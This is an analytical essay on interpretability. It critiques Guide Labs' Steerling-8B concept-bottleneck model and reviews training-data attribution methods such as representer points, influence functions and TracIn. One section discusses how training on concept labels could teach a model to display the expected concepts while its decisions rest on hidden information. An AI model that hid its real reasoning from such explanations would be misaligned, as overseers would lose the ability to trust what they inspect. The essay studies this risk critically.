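The known part k̂ is a sum over the labelled concepts, where each concept's learned direction is multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In its final form, the model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position.

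The last step to the logit is linear, so with W for a token's list of weights, the logit splits the same way:

logit = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W.

In an invented example with two numbers instead of 4,096, the hidden state is (2.4, 1.1) and the weights for the word "oven" are (2, −1).

| Part of the hidden state | Value | Contribution to "oven" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "cooking": 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
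| Known concept "medicine": 0.1 × (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | −0.3 |
| An unknown concept: 0.5 × (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 |
| Total | (2.4, 1.1) | 3.7 |

Cooking accounts for nearly all of the score. Halving its activation while leaving the other parts alone would lower the logit by exactly 1.8. But explaining why the model chose "oven" also requires comparing the contributions to "oven" with those to other words. If cooking also added 3.6 to the logit of every other word, removing it wouldn't change the probabilities.

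The exactness is also less of an achievement than it sounds, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts would add up to h even if all the concept directions were random. With the residual included, the output weights receive the full h, as in any other transformer. The usefulness of the decomposition depends on how large each part is, whether the concept names are right, and how well the model works without the residual. To encourage the model to rely on concepts, Guide Labs randomly zeroed some of the residual during training and often replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones.

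Madsen and colleagues write that the concept module avoids superposition by construction, which is true only in the limited sense that each concept has its own direction. The 134,928 directions share 4,096 dimensions, so most of them must overlap. The directions for unknown concepts are packed even more tightly, into 256 dimensions, because Guide Labs compressed them to save memory. The main difference from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is that a quarter of the module's entries had names before training began.

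### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five things about a given type of explanation:

1. **Nativeness:** the quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters one of those quantities.
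3. **Validity:** the model met alterations of that kind during training.
4. **Interpretation:** the human description of each quantity is accurate.
5. **Coverage:** the quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

Rudin found something close to agreement missing when an imitation model used race and the black box did not. Validity is the main reason for choosing a diffusion model. To test whether a word in the prompt mattered, an investigator has to replace it with something, and ordinary language models aren't trained on blanks. Steerling was trained on masked tokens throughout, so its response to one is less likely to be an artifact of unfamiliar input.

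The definition is useful because a model can meet some conditions and fail others. Leakage, for instance, breaks the fourth condition but not the first three. But as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the definition covers particular questions and not the whole model. The sum explains the step from h to the logit. If "medicine" is active in a sentence about ovens, the sum shows how that affected the next word but not how 32 layers of attention and MLP blocks activated the concept. Steerling can estimate which prompt tokens influenced a word, but the steps in between are as opaque as in other transformers.

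### How much the named concepts carry

For coverage, the headline number is a "concept contribution" of 0.876. It is the average of

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is a part's contribution to the logit, without its sign. In the "oven" example, this is (3.3 + 0.5)/3.9, or about 0.97. If the known concepts had contributed 0.5 and the unknown ones 3.3, the score would be the same, although a reader would recognise far less of the explanation. A high score therefore shows that the residual is small, not that named concepts do the work.

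Madsen and colleagues don't report the known concepts' share separately from the unknown concepts' share. Guide Labs' February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also combines the two, at over 84 percent. In one of the smaller experiments in Madsen and colleagues' paper, on a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, storing the unknown concepts' directions in full instead of compressed raised the combined contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90. Nothing about the known concepts had changed, so a higher combined share can come entirely from the unknown ones. The known concepts' share would be easy to calculate, because Guide Labs has published a notebook that splits each token's logit into its known, unknown and residual parts.

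Another problem is that the score ignores signs, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the known concepts added 10 to a logit, the unknown ones subtracted 10, and the residual added 3.7, the score would be 0.84, even though the entire net logit would come from the residual.

Removing the residual from the finished model gives better evidence because it is an intervention. According to the release announcement, this had only a small effect on performance on several benchmark tasks, which suggests that the two groups of concepts together supply most of the information used in those tasks. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how well the model performs with the named ones alone.

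People can name unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* includes examples such as British spelling and broken Unicode characters. However, these names can be wrong in the same ways as the labels of sparse autoencoder features.

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier design with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts. They called interpretability a "fixed tax" on performance. The 2026 paper compares the two designs at the smaller scale. The model without the residual had a higher loss throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with a residual and 0.25 for guessing. Guide Labs kept the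 residual because of this gap.

This is a measured trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although the paper argues against such a trade-off. It arose even though most of the concepts had no names, so a bottleneck made only of the 33,000 named ones would presumably reduce accuracy more. Other choices improved interpretability without reducing accuracy. For example, the match between concepts and their names rose from about 2.6 to 3.7 out of 5 when training kept replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones half of the time, instead of phasing this out.

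### The scaling study

To measure what the concept module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. One was autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the next token from those before it, as most language models do. Another used Steerling's kind of diffusion. The other two were the same designs with the concept module added. For each family they fixed four amounts of computing power, trained models of several sizes at each, and estimated the lowest loss that each amount could buy. They then fitted a power law, in which

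lowest loss = a × (compute)^α.

With α = −0.060, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13 percent. A second fitted formula includes a limit that the loss approaches as model size and data grow without bound. The table gives 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Family | Loss exponent α | Limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
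| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

A separate exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Adding concepts raised it from 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55) to 0.62 (0.58 to 0.70) in the autoregressive family. In the diffusion family it rose from 0.63 to 0.69, which is still within the plain models' interval of 0.54 to 0.71.

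Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and no growing penalty. But the offset is in the exponents, so the difference in loss changes with compute. Taken literally, the fitted exponents mean that with every tenfold increase in compute, the loss of the concept models falls relative to that of the plain ones, by about 2 percent for autoregressive models and about 4 percent for diffusion models, so the concept models would eventually become better.

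The paper attributes the concept models' apparently steep curve to the list of concepts, which is equally long for every model and so takes up a larger share of the small ones. The smallest backbone has 9 million parameters, and the concept module adds 74 million, or 89 percent of the total. In Steerling the module accounts for about 4 percent. The small concept models therefore start with an artificially high loss, which falls faster with size because the module's share shrinks. The explanation is plausible, but it also makes the small models a poor guide to how much concepts hurt performance in large ones.

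The limits in the table are even harder to believe. They imply that the concept module would lower an autoregressive model's loss by 0.66 with unlimited resources. The interval for the diffusion models with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47, which is too wide to be of much use.

The range of compute is narrower than the paper's stated "three orders of magnitude". The four levels span a factor of 17 for the plain families, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and a factor of 31 for those with concepts. Together, all the levels span a factor of about 50. The range exceeds a factor of a thousand only if it includes Steerling itself, at 7.6 × 10²² operations, and the paper has no 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without concepts to compare it with.

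Steerling provides a test of the formula. Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict a loss of 2.61, and the measured loss was 2.72. The model therefore gave the right tokens about 10 percent less probability than expected, as a geometric average. That is a decent result for an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute of the largest small-scale runs. A straight-line fit predicted 2.25, which was much further off. The formula's accuracy is evidence that models with concepts improve fairly predictably, but it can't show how good Steerling would have been without concepts.

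### Comparison with other language models

On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8 percent. This gap is the basis for the claim that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of its peers. Steerling beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but was well behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3), and none of these models is recent.

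The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions. It scored 33.6 percent on a partly different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4 percent average of five peer models.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concepts. The peer models used more compute and different training data, and Madsen and colleagues report mistakes in their first run that had little to do with interpretability. Their schedule masked too many tokens late in training, which lowered scores on knowledge questions, and their data contained too little code and mathematics. A second stage of training on 150 billion tokens fixed much of this and raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 14 to 44 percent. Steerling is therefore good evidence that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but these comparisons could understate or overstate how much the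 module reduces performance.

### Whether larger models become easier to understand

A bolder claim is that interpretability improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures: how well the module detects known concepts, how little the known and unknown parts overlap, the concept contribution, and how well each concept's direction matches its name. All four improved with compute in both families. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that increasing model size mainly improves detection and separation, while more training text mainly improves the match between directions and names. The paper presents the improvement with scale as contrary to the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

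Training directly optimized three of the four measures, so their improvement is unsurprising. The measures also cover only the concept module. The layers that produce h get larger and more numerous, and the study doesn't measure whether anyone can understand them.

Steerling's detection error of 0.002 is hard to judge on its own because it is averaged over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the labelling model's test, a chunk received about eight labels. A module that learned nothing and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have an error of about 0.0022. The release announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts, which no constant guess could reach.

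Steerling scored 1.55 on separation, where lower is better. Madsen and colleagues stress that this beats the 2.16 they had predicted from compute alone. But their more detailed formula, which uses size and data separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62, so the actual score was two and a half times as high as it should have been by that formula. The score rose to 2.86 with instruction training. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that concepts may show up differently in conversations than in ordinary text.

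### Training on the measure of interpretability

Soon after the release, a reader objected in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* that Guide Labs had trained the model on the concepts that are supposed to reveal its reasoning. AI safety researchers sometimes call this "the most forbidden technique". The worry is that a model trained to show the right concepts will learn to show them while its decisions depend on something else.

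The post has no reply from Guide Labs, but the technical report contains something like an answer. Each concept adds a definite amount to each logit, so the concepts are part of the model's computation. Madsen and colleagues also point out that nothing in the main training objective connects a concept's direction with particular words. Yet when a language model rated how well the words each direction promotes most match the concept's name, the average score was 3.73 out of 5 at the end of the main training run. There is no obvious reason why a model that had only learned to satisfy the label detector would score this well.

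The second stage of training weakens this defence slightly, because Guide Labs added an objective that connects directions with words. It rewards the model for producing words typical of a concept when someone injects that concept's direction. But the match rose only from 3.73 to 3.77, so nearly all of it existed before the second stage.

Leakage is the more serious form of the objection, and it remains unresolved. Madsen and colleagues write that training on the model's own concept predictions can make those predictions carry hidden information, so they began by substituting the correct labels. In the second stage they phased out the substitution completely, because no labels are available when people use the model. The last 150 billion tokens and the instruction training therefore took place largely under the conditions they had warned about. None of their four measures would detect any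 resulting leakage. A direct test would be to try to recover the athletes' gender from the exact value of "sports".

### Changing the output through concepts

If the concepts mean what their names suggest, a user should be able to control the model with them. Guide Labs does this by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in the transformer's layers, before those states reach the concept module. A language model rated each resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, and from 0 to 2 on how well it read.

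After the main training run, steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than naming and describing them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but it produced much worse text (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The second training stage therefore included practice with injected concepts, which raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15, about what prompting had achieved before that stage.

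Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use the concepts to correct medical mistakes. They gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent care. Before any edits, it missed 85 hazards and caught 47 in the set written by physicians. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and changed their activations. Surprisingly, the best of the main settings was to switch these concepts off. This corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the edits seem to have disrupted the answers more than they corrected them.

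The experiment covers one difficult task and uses a keyword search to judge whether the model had spotted a hazard. Basu and colleagues also describe the whole library as medical, although only about 8 percent of its concepts belong to medicine. They set the activations in the concept module directly, whereas Guide Labs injects directions into earlier layers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* also controls Steerling through its early layers, although changing the concept activations was enough for every other model in its comparison. Guide Labs' own method of strengthening a concept thus changes the computation that comes before the exact sum, even though the sum seems to allow control by editing a single term.

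### Finding similar training text

Steerling's third kind of explanation is a list of training passages related to an output. Madsen and colleagues define it as a search for the training examples D whose representations are most similar to that of x:

the top results by similarity( r(x), r(D) ),

where r is the model's own encoder. They state plainly that this shows similarity and not causation, and that they make no claim about what would happen if someone removed a passage and trained the model again. The results are meaningful by construction, they argue, when the encoder used for the search is also the one that feeds the model's predictions.

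The system they built does not meet that condition. Its index holds about 11 billion chunks, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a different model, a version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which Guide Labs had already run over the corpus to label it. Steerling's representations have 4,096 numbers and can't be compared with these. Guide Labs therefore trained a small network to translate between them:

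1. Steerling reads a chunk of its output, and the software averages the hidden states over the chunk's tokens.
2. The translating network, with about 15 million parameters, turns the average into 1,024 numbers.
3. The software searches the index for the chunks with the most similar numbers.

The translating network was trained to match what the Qwen model produces for the same chunk. If it did this perfectly, the search would return the same results as giving the output text directly to the Qwen model, without Steerling. Training therefore counts anything specific to how Steerling represents the text as an error. The results may well be useful for finding sources on the same subject, but they are weak evidence about which training passages Steerling represents as similar. By contrast, in PRISM, a language model that predicts through learned prototypes, the link to training examples is part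 of the prediction.

Madsen and colleagues report that the index finds the right chunk among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. In that test, they searched for chunks already in the index, using the chunks' stored numbers. The result shows that compressing the index did little harm, but the test didn't check the translation from Steerling or whether the passages were related to the output.

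Guide Labs makes stronger claims in its announcements than in its paper. In February, the company wrote that the model could trace its output to the training data that "drove" it. In March, it promised in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) to trace harmful text back to the specific documents "that shaped it". Both claims are causal, and a search for similar text cannot establish them without further experiments.

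## Explaining a classifier's prediction by its training examples

Guide Labs retrieves training passages for Steerling-8B's predictions, but the model doesn't use those passages to make them. In an ordinary classifier, the link between a prediction and the training examples can be much more direct. The last layer scores each class by multiplying the input's representation by a list of weights, and training forms those weights by adding and subtracting the representations of training examples. Under the right conditions, the score is therefore a sum with one term for each training example.

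### The representer theorem

Let f(x) be the representation of input x that reaches the last layer, and w the weights for one class. The score is w·f(x), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose that training minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where Lᵢ is the loss on training example i and the second term, the regulariser, penalises large weights. Once training has converged, the gradient is zero:

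Σᵢ Lᵢ′ f(xᵢ) + λw = 0.

Here Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example i rises with its score. Solving for w gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −Lᵢ′/λ,

and multiplying both sides by f(x) gives

score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)·f(x).

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applied a representer theorem, a kind of result already familiar for simpler models, to deep networks. The theorem expresses a prediction as a sum over training examples, where each term is a weight times the similarity between the example's representation and the input's. The derivation uses only the last layer, so the network can have any number of layers below it.

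With the usual loss of −log p, αᵢ is (1 − p)/λ for the example's labelled class and −p/λ for every other class, where p is the probability that the model gives that class. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 99 percent for an image labelled "dog", the image's weight for that class is 0.01/λ. At 40 percent, the weight would be 0.6/λ, which is 60 times as large. A near copy of the query can therefore contribute very little, while a less similar image can contribute a lot if the model gives its label a low probability. A search by similarity alone doesn't account for these weights.

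### A case with two training examples

The smallest useful case has one input, one output and the training examples (1, 1) and (2, 3). The model predicts w times the input, so the input is its own representation. Ridge regression, which is ordinary regression plus the penalty on large weights, minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 3)² + ½w².

The derivative is 6w − 7, so the slope is 7/6 and the prediction at input 3 is 3.5. The line passes 1/6 above the first example and 2/3 below the second, which makes their weights −1/6 and 2/3:

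3.5 = (−1/6)(1 × 3) + (2/3)(2 × 3) = −0.5 + 4.0.

If one deletes the first example and refits the model, leaving the other terms unchanged, the slope becomes 6/5 and the prediction 3.6, rather than the 4.0 that one might expect. If one deletes the second example instead, the slope is 1/2 and the prediction 1.5, rather than −0.5.

The split does not predict the effect of removing an example, because each weight depends on all the examples. When the second example is removed, the line drops to half a unit below the first example. The first example's weight changes from −1/6 to +1/2, and its contribution from −0.5 to +1.5.

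Exact splits are easy to find here too. The slope of 7/6 equals 7/6 times the first input plus zero times the second, so another exact split credits the first example with the whole 3.5. The representer split, −0.5 and +4.0, is preferable because it measures how strongly each example pushes the prediction at the end of training. At the fitted slope, the first example pushes the prediction down in proportion to 0.5 at each further step of gradient descent, the second pushes it up in proportion to 4.0, and the penalty pushes it down in proportion to 3.5. These pushes cancel, so the slope no longer changes.

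### Representer points in image classifiers

Most trained networks have not reached a zero gradient. Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze everything below the last layer and train a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's output probabilities. They tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The new layer's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original ones on both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute.

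The match shows that the sum reproduces the predictions, but it doesn't validate the weights. The new layer learns from the old network's probabilities instead of the labels, so αᵢ is proportional to the gap between the old and new probabilities on image i, and measures how hard the old network's output on that image was to imitate. Garima, Liu and colleagues also object in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) that the retrained model differs from the original, so the explanation may not be faithful to the original.

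In the best-known example from Yeh and colleagues, a classifier of animal photographs was more than 90 percent accurate overall but got 15 of 181 test images of antelopes wrong, labeling 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the "antelope" score most. Each of the four showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had trained the model to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside something large.

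The labels are confusing, and anyone cleaning the data would want to know about them. The causal explanation is less secure, because it accounts for a low score for "antelope" but not for the model's choice of "deer", which was not the label on any of the images described. Finding the same four images every time is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that representer points and similar methods favour training examples with a high loss, so all test images of one class tend to get nearly the same list. Yeh and colleagues did not relabel the four images, retrain the model and count the errors again, which would have tested the causal explanation.

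Finding wrong labels is a common test of these methods, and the results conflict. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in a set of cars and horses, which reduced test accuracy to 55 percent, and then corrected labels in order of the size of α. This found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and far more than random checking. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a rival method, found representer points no better than chance. They scored 0.50 on handwritten digits and 0.53 on CIFAR-10, where random ranking scores 0.5, while influence functions scored 0.99 and 0.91. But *DualView* ranked images by their total contributions over the test set, not by α alone.

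Another test by Yolcu and colleagues reversed the order of the methods. They altered some training images of one class in a fixed way, then altered test images from other classes in the same way and kept those that the model now put in the first class. They therefore knew what had caused these mistakes. Representer points ranked an altered training image first in every case on digits and in 60 percent of cases on CIFAR-10, where only 72 test images qualified. Chance would give 3 percent. Influence functions, restricted to the last layer to save time, never ranked an altered image first. A method that is good at finding strange examples can evidently be useless for finding the ones behind a particular mistake.

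### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how deleting a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them for small regressions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method calculates how the fitted model would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight, then extrapolates to removing the example.

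Let J(θ) be the full training objective and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. Add ε times the loss on example z. The new minimum θ̂ + Δ satisfies

∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

The gradient of J is zero at θ̂, so for a small Δ it is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how J curves in every direction. Dropping the terms that shrink faster than ε leaves

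HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Removing z means setting ε to −1. The loss on a test example t then changes by about

∇L(t, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

(Koh and Liang average the losses instead of adding them, which puts a factor of 1/n in front.) Replacing the first term with the gradient of the prediction gives the change in the prediction.

H⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples. If many of them constrain the parameters in some direction, J curves steeply in that direction, and removing one example has little effect. Koh and Liang showed with handwritten digits that leaving out H⁻¹ can give even the sign of an example's influence wrong. Without it, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but removing some of those 7s would have reduced the loss on that test image.

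In the ridge example, H is 6. The loss gradients are 1/6 for the first training example and −4/3 for the second, and the prediction at input 3 changes by 3 per unit of slope.

| | Example (1, 1) | Example (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the representer split | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| Actual change in prediction on deletion | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| Change estimated by the influence function | +0.08 | −0.67 |

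The first estimate is close, but the second is only a third of the true change because the formula keeps the curvature at 6, even though deleting the second example removes 4 of it. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a correction that here amounts to using the remaining curvature, 5 or 2, which gives the exact changes of +0.1 and −2.0. A single example rarely supplies so much of the curvature when there are thousands of examples and few parameters, but it can when there are at least as many parameters as examples. The paper finds plain influence functions comparatively inaccurate in such models.

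The effect of deleting a group of examples is harder to estimate. The rescaled method adds up its estimates for single examples, which gives a fall of 1.9 for deleting both. The prediction actually falls by 3.5, because only the penalty remains once both are gone, and the slope is then zero. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) reports that methods that also adjust for the removal of the group as a whole are substantially more accurate, especially when the group is large.

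Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining. For logistic regression on digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples was still good, at 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they continued training from its existing weights instead of starting from scratch.

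Their hospital example shows that the method can help even with a model that people can read. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model then made many mistakes on children. Its coefficients did not clearly show the problem, since 14 of the 127 variables had larger coefficients than the variable marking a child. But when they applied the influence function to one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

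A further experiment used an image network called Inception, with only its last layer retrained to tell dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. Koh and Liang then used influence estimates to design imperceptible changes to training images that should make the model misclassify a chosen test image. For 335 of 591 test images, changing one of the 1,800 training images and retraining the last layer was enough to flip the prediction, and changing ten was enough for all but one. This is strong evidence that the estimates track causes, because retraining confirmed the expected flips, but it covers only what the last layer learned.

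Influence can also mislead when a model fits its training data very well. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) expresses influence as how much a prediction responds to a change in an example's label, multiplied by the model's remaining error on that example. In the ridge example, raising the second example's output from 3 to 4 raises the prediction by 1.0, and the remaining error is 2/3, so its influence is the 0.67 in the table. If the line had passed exactly through that example, its influence would have been zero, although changing its output would have changed the prediction just as much. When a classifier is nearly certain about all its training labels, every example will therefore look unimportant. Flat losses probably also explain why Yeh and colleagues found that more than 30 percent of CIFAR-10 test images had an influence of exactly zero from every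 training image.

### TracIn

Garima and colleagues avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. A gradient step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on a test example t by about η∇L(z)·∇L(t). Their method, TracIn, adds this up over saved copies of the model from different points in training:

TracIn(z, t) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ)·∇L(t, θₖ).

TracIn doesn't require training to have converged or to have a single best solution. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels wrong, it placed more than 80 percent of the mislabeled examples in the first fifth of its ranking of the training data, while influence functions and representer points placed fewer than 50 percent there.

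Garima and colleagues also argue that the effect of deleting an example is the wrong measure of its influence when the data contains copies of it. If the example (2, 3) appears twice in the ridge problem, the prediction at 3 is 3.9. Deleting one copy lowers it by only 0.4, but deleting both lowers it by 2.4. TracIn gives both copies credit for the training steps they caused. However, it describes only one training run and cannot show whether the model would have learned the same thing from other examples.

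### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, does similar bookkeeping for the prediction itself. If the training steps are tiny, the prediction y(x) changes during training at the rate

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ).

Kₜ is large when changes to the weights that raise the prediction for x also raise it for xᵢ. Adding it up over the whole of training gives the path kernel K, and the final prediction is

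y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where b is the untrained model's prediction and aᵢ is an average of −Lᵢ′ over training, weighted by Kₜ. This looks like a kernel machine, an older type of model that stores training examples and predicts from its similarity to them. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". He also doubted the common view that deep networks discover new representations.

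In a real kernel machine, the weights aᵢ are the same for every query. Here aᵢ is an average that depends on Kₜ(x, xᵢ), so it changes with x, as Domingos concedes in a remark after the proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret and point out that the network's rate of change at each moment, rather than the finished network, is exactly a kernel machine. If the weights may vary with the query, one can write any function in this form with any kernel that is never zero, so the form alone is almost uninformative without an account of how training produced the weights.

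Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, partly answer the objection. Treating a classifier's log-probabilities as its output gives the loss −log p a constant slope, so the weights no longer vary with the query. They also replace the tiny steps with real ones, because they found that steps of the usual size depart noticeably from the smooth path Domingos assumes. Their version requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input. It also moves all the information that was in the weights into the kernel, and calculating the kernel requires the network's parameters from every training step.

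The contributions still depend on the training path, and the ridge example shows how strongly. If training starts from a slope of zero and takes tiny steps until the step size times the number of steps reaches 1, the prediction at input 3 is already 3.5 to one decimal place. The first example has contributed +0.1, the second +6.3 and the penalty −2.9. If training continues until that product reaches 10, the prediction is still 3.5, but the contributions are now −4.4, +42.3 and −34.4. The first example has gone from slightly raising the prediction to lowering it substantially, while the model has hardly changed. This happens because, after convergence, each further unit of that product adds −0.5, +4.0 and −3.5 to the three contributions, and these amounts cancel in the prediction.

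Domingos's doubt about learned representations doesn't follow either. The gradients in Kₜ come from the network at time t, so the kernel incorporates whatever representation the network has learned by then, and its measure of similarity changes as the network learns. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend his formula to training methods used in practice, such as Adam, though only for the average prediction over random training runs. They note that a fixed kernel describes infinitely wide networks, and that real networks outperform such kernels by substantial margins.

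### What deep networks violate

Influence functions assume that the objective is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. A deep network has many low points, and *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes how a small change in the data can lead training to a different one, which calculations around the old solution can't predict. Retraining with another random seed also changes the model, so deleting an example has no single effect, and measuring its average effect would require many runs with and without the example.

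Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources and found that three of them matter most:

- Influence functions describe what happens if training continues from the current weights, whereas people usually want to know about training from scratch.
- To make H invertible, researchers add a damping term, which has the effect of keeping the new weights near the old ones.
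- If the network hasn't converged, part of the change after retraining comes merely from training for longer.

The other two errors, from the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate handling of H⁻¹, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are fairly accurate for a different question, which is how the network would change if one removed the example's contribution to the training loss while keeping the network's predictions and weights close to their current values. The estimates are often good enough for finding mislabelled data, but they don't show that the network would never have learned something without a certain example. The correlation of 0.86 that Koh and Liang found is consistent with this, because they retrained from the existing weights and so avoided the first error.

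The representer theorem avoids most of these difficulties, because fitting a last layer to frozen representations is a convex problem that can be solved almost exactly. But the training examples also shaped the earlier layers. If one had been missing from the start, the representations f(xᵢ) of all the remaining examples, and that of the query, might have been different. The sum treats the similarities between representations as fixed, so it can show that a test image of an antelope has a representation close to those of some mislabelled images, but not which training images led the network to represent them alike.

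This gap matters in practice. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some deliberate corruptions of training data leave clear traces in a network's last layer, while others show up only in its first. They also quote Yeh and colleagues, who in a later paper called last-layer representations potentially "too reductive". In the dog and fish experiment, Inception had already learned its representation from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The influence scores cover 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish but leave out the other photographs from which the network learned the features it uses to recognize fish.

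## Testing whether retrieved training text caused the output

Koh and Liang could check their influence scores by retraining a small classifier. Large language models cost too much to retrain for every suspect document, so researchers often can't tell whether an attribution method has found the right text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching a model facts they had made up.

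### Facts with a known source

For their benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They added tokens to its vocabulary for invented functions and their answers. Each function returns the same answer whatever number it receives, so f7 always returns v7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in formats such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. None of them contains the phrase "the output of", which appears in test questions such as "The output of f7(67) is". Since f7 and v7 did not exist before fine-tuning, the model can only have learned their connection from the documents about f7.

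A second task uses ordinary words. The documents describe how a depot sorts objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue, and any other suitcase goes to the Cedar queue. The test question is about a valise with a combination of properties that appears in none of the documents.

The main experiments used 50 facts, with up to 50 documents for each. Some versions of the function task also included one distractor for every real document. A distractor such as "The output of g7(31) is v7" copies the wording of the test question but is about a different function.

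For each question, an attribution method ranks all the documents. If 50 documents state the fact, the method's recall is the share of those 50 that appear in its top 50. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

### The methods compared

EK-FAC and TRAK both approximate the influence function, which is the product of the gradient for a training document, the inverse Hessian H⁻¹, and the gradient for a question. Fine-tuning trained about 130 million weights per model, so the full H would have more than 10¹⁶ entries.

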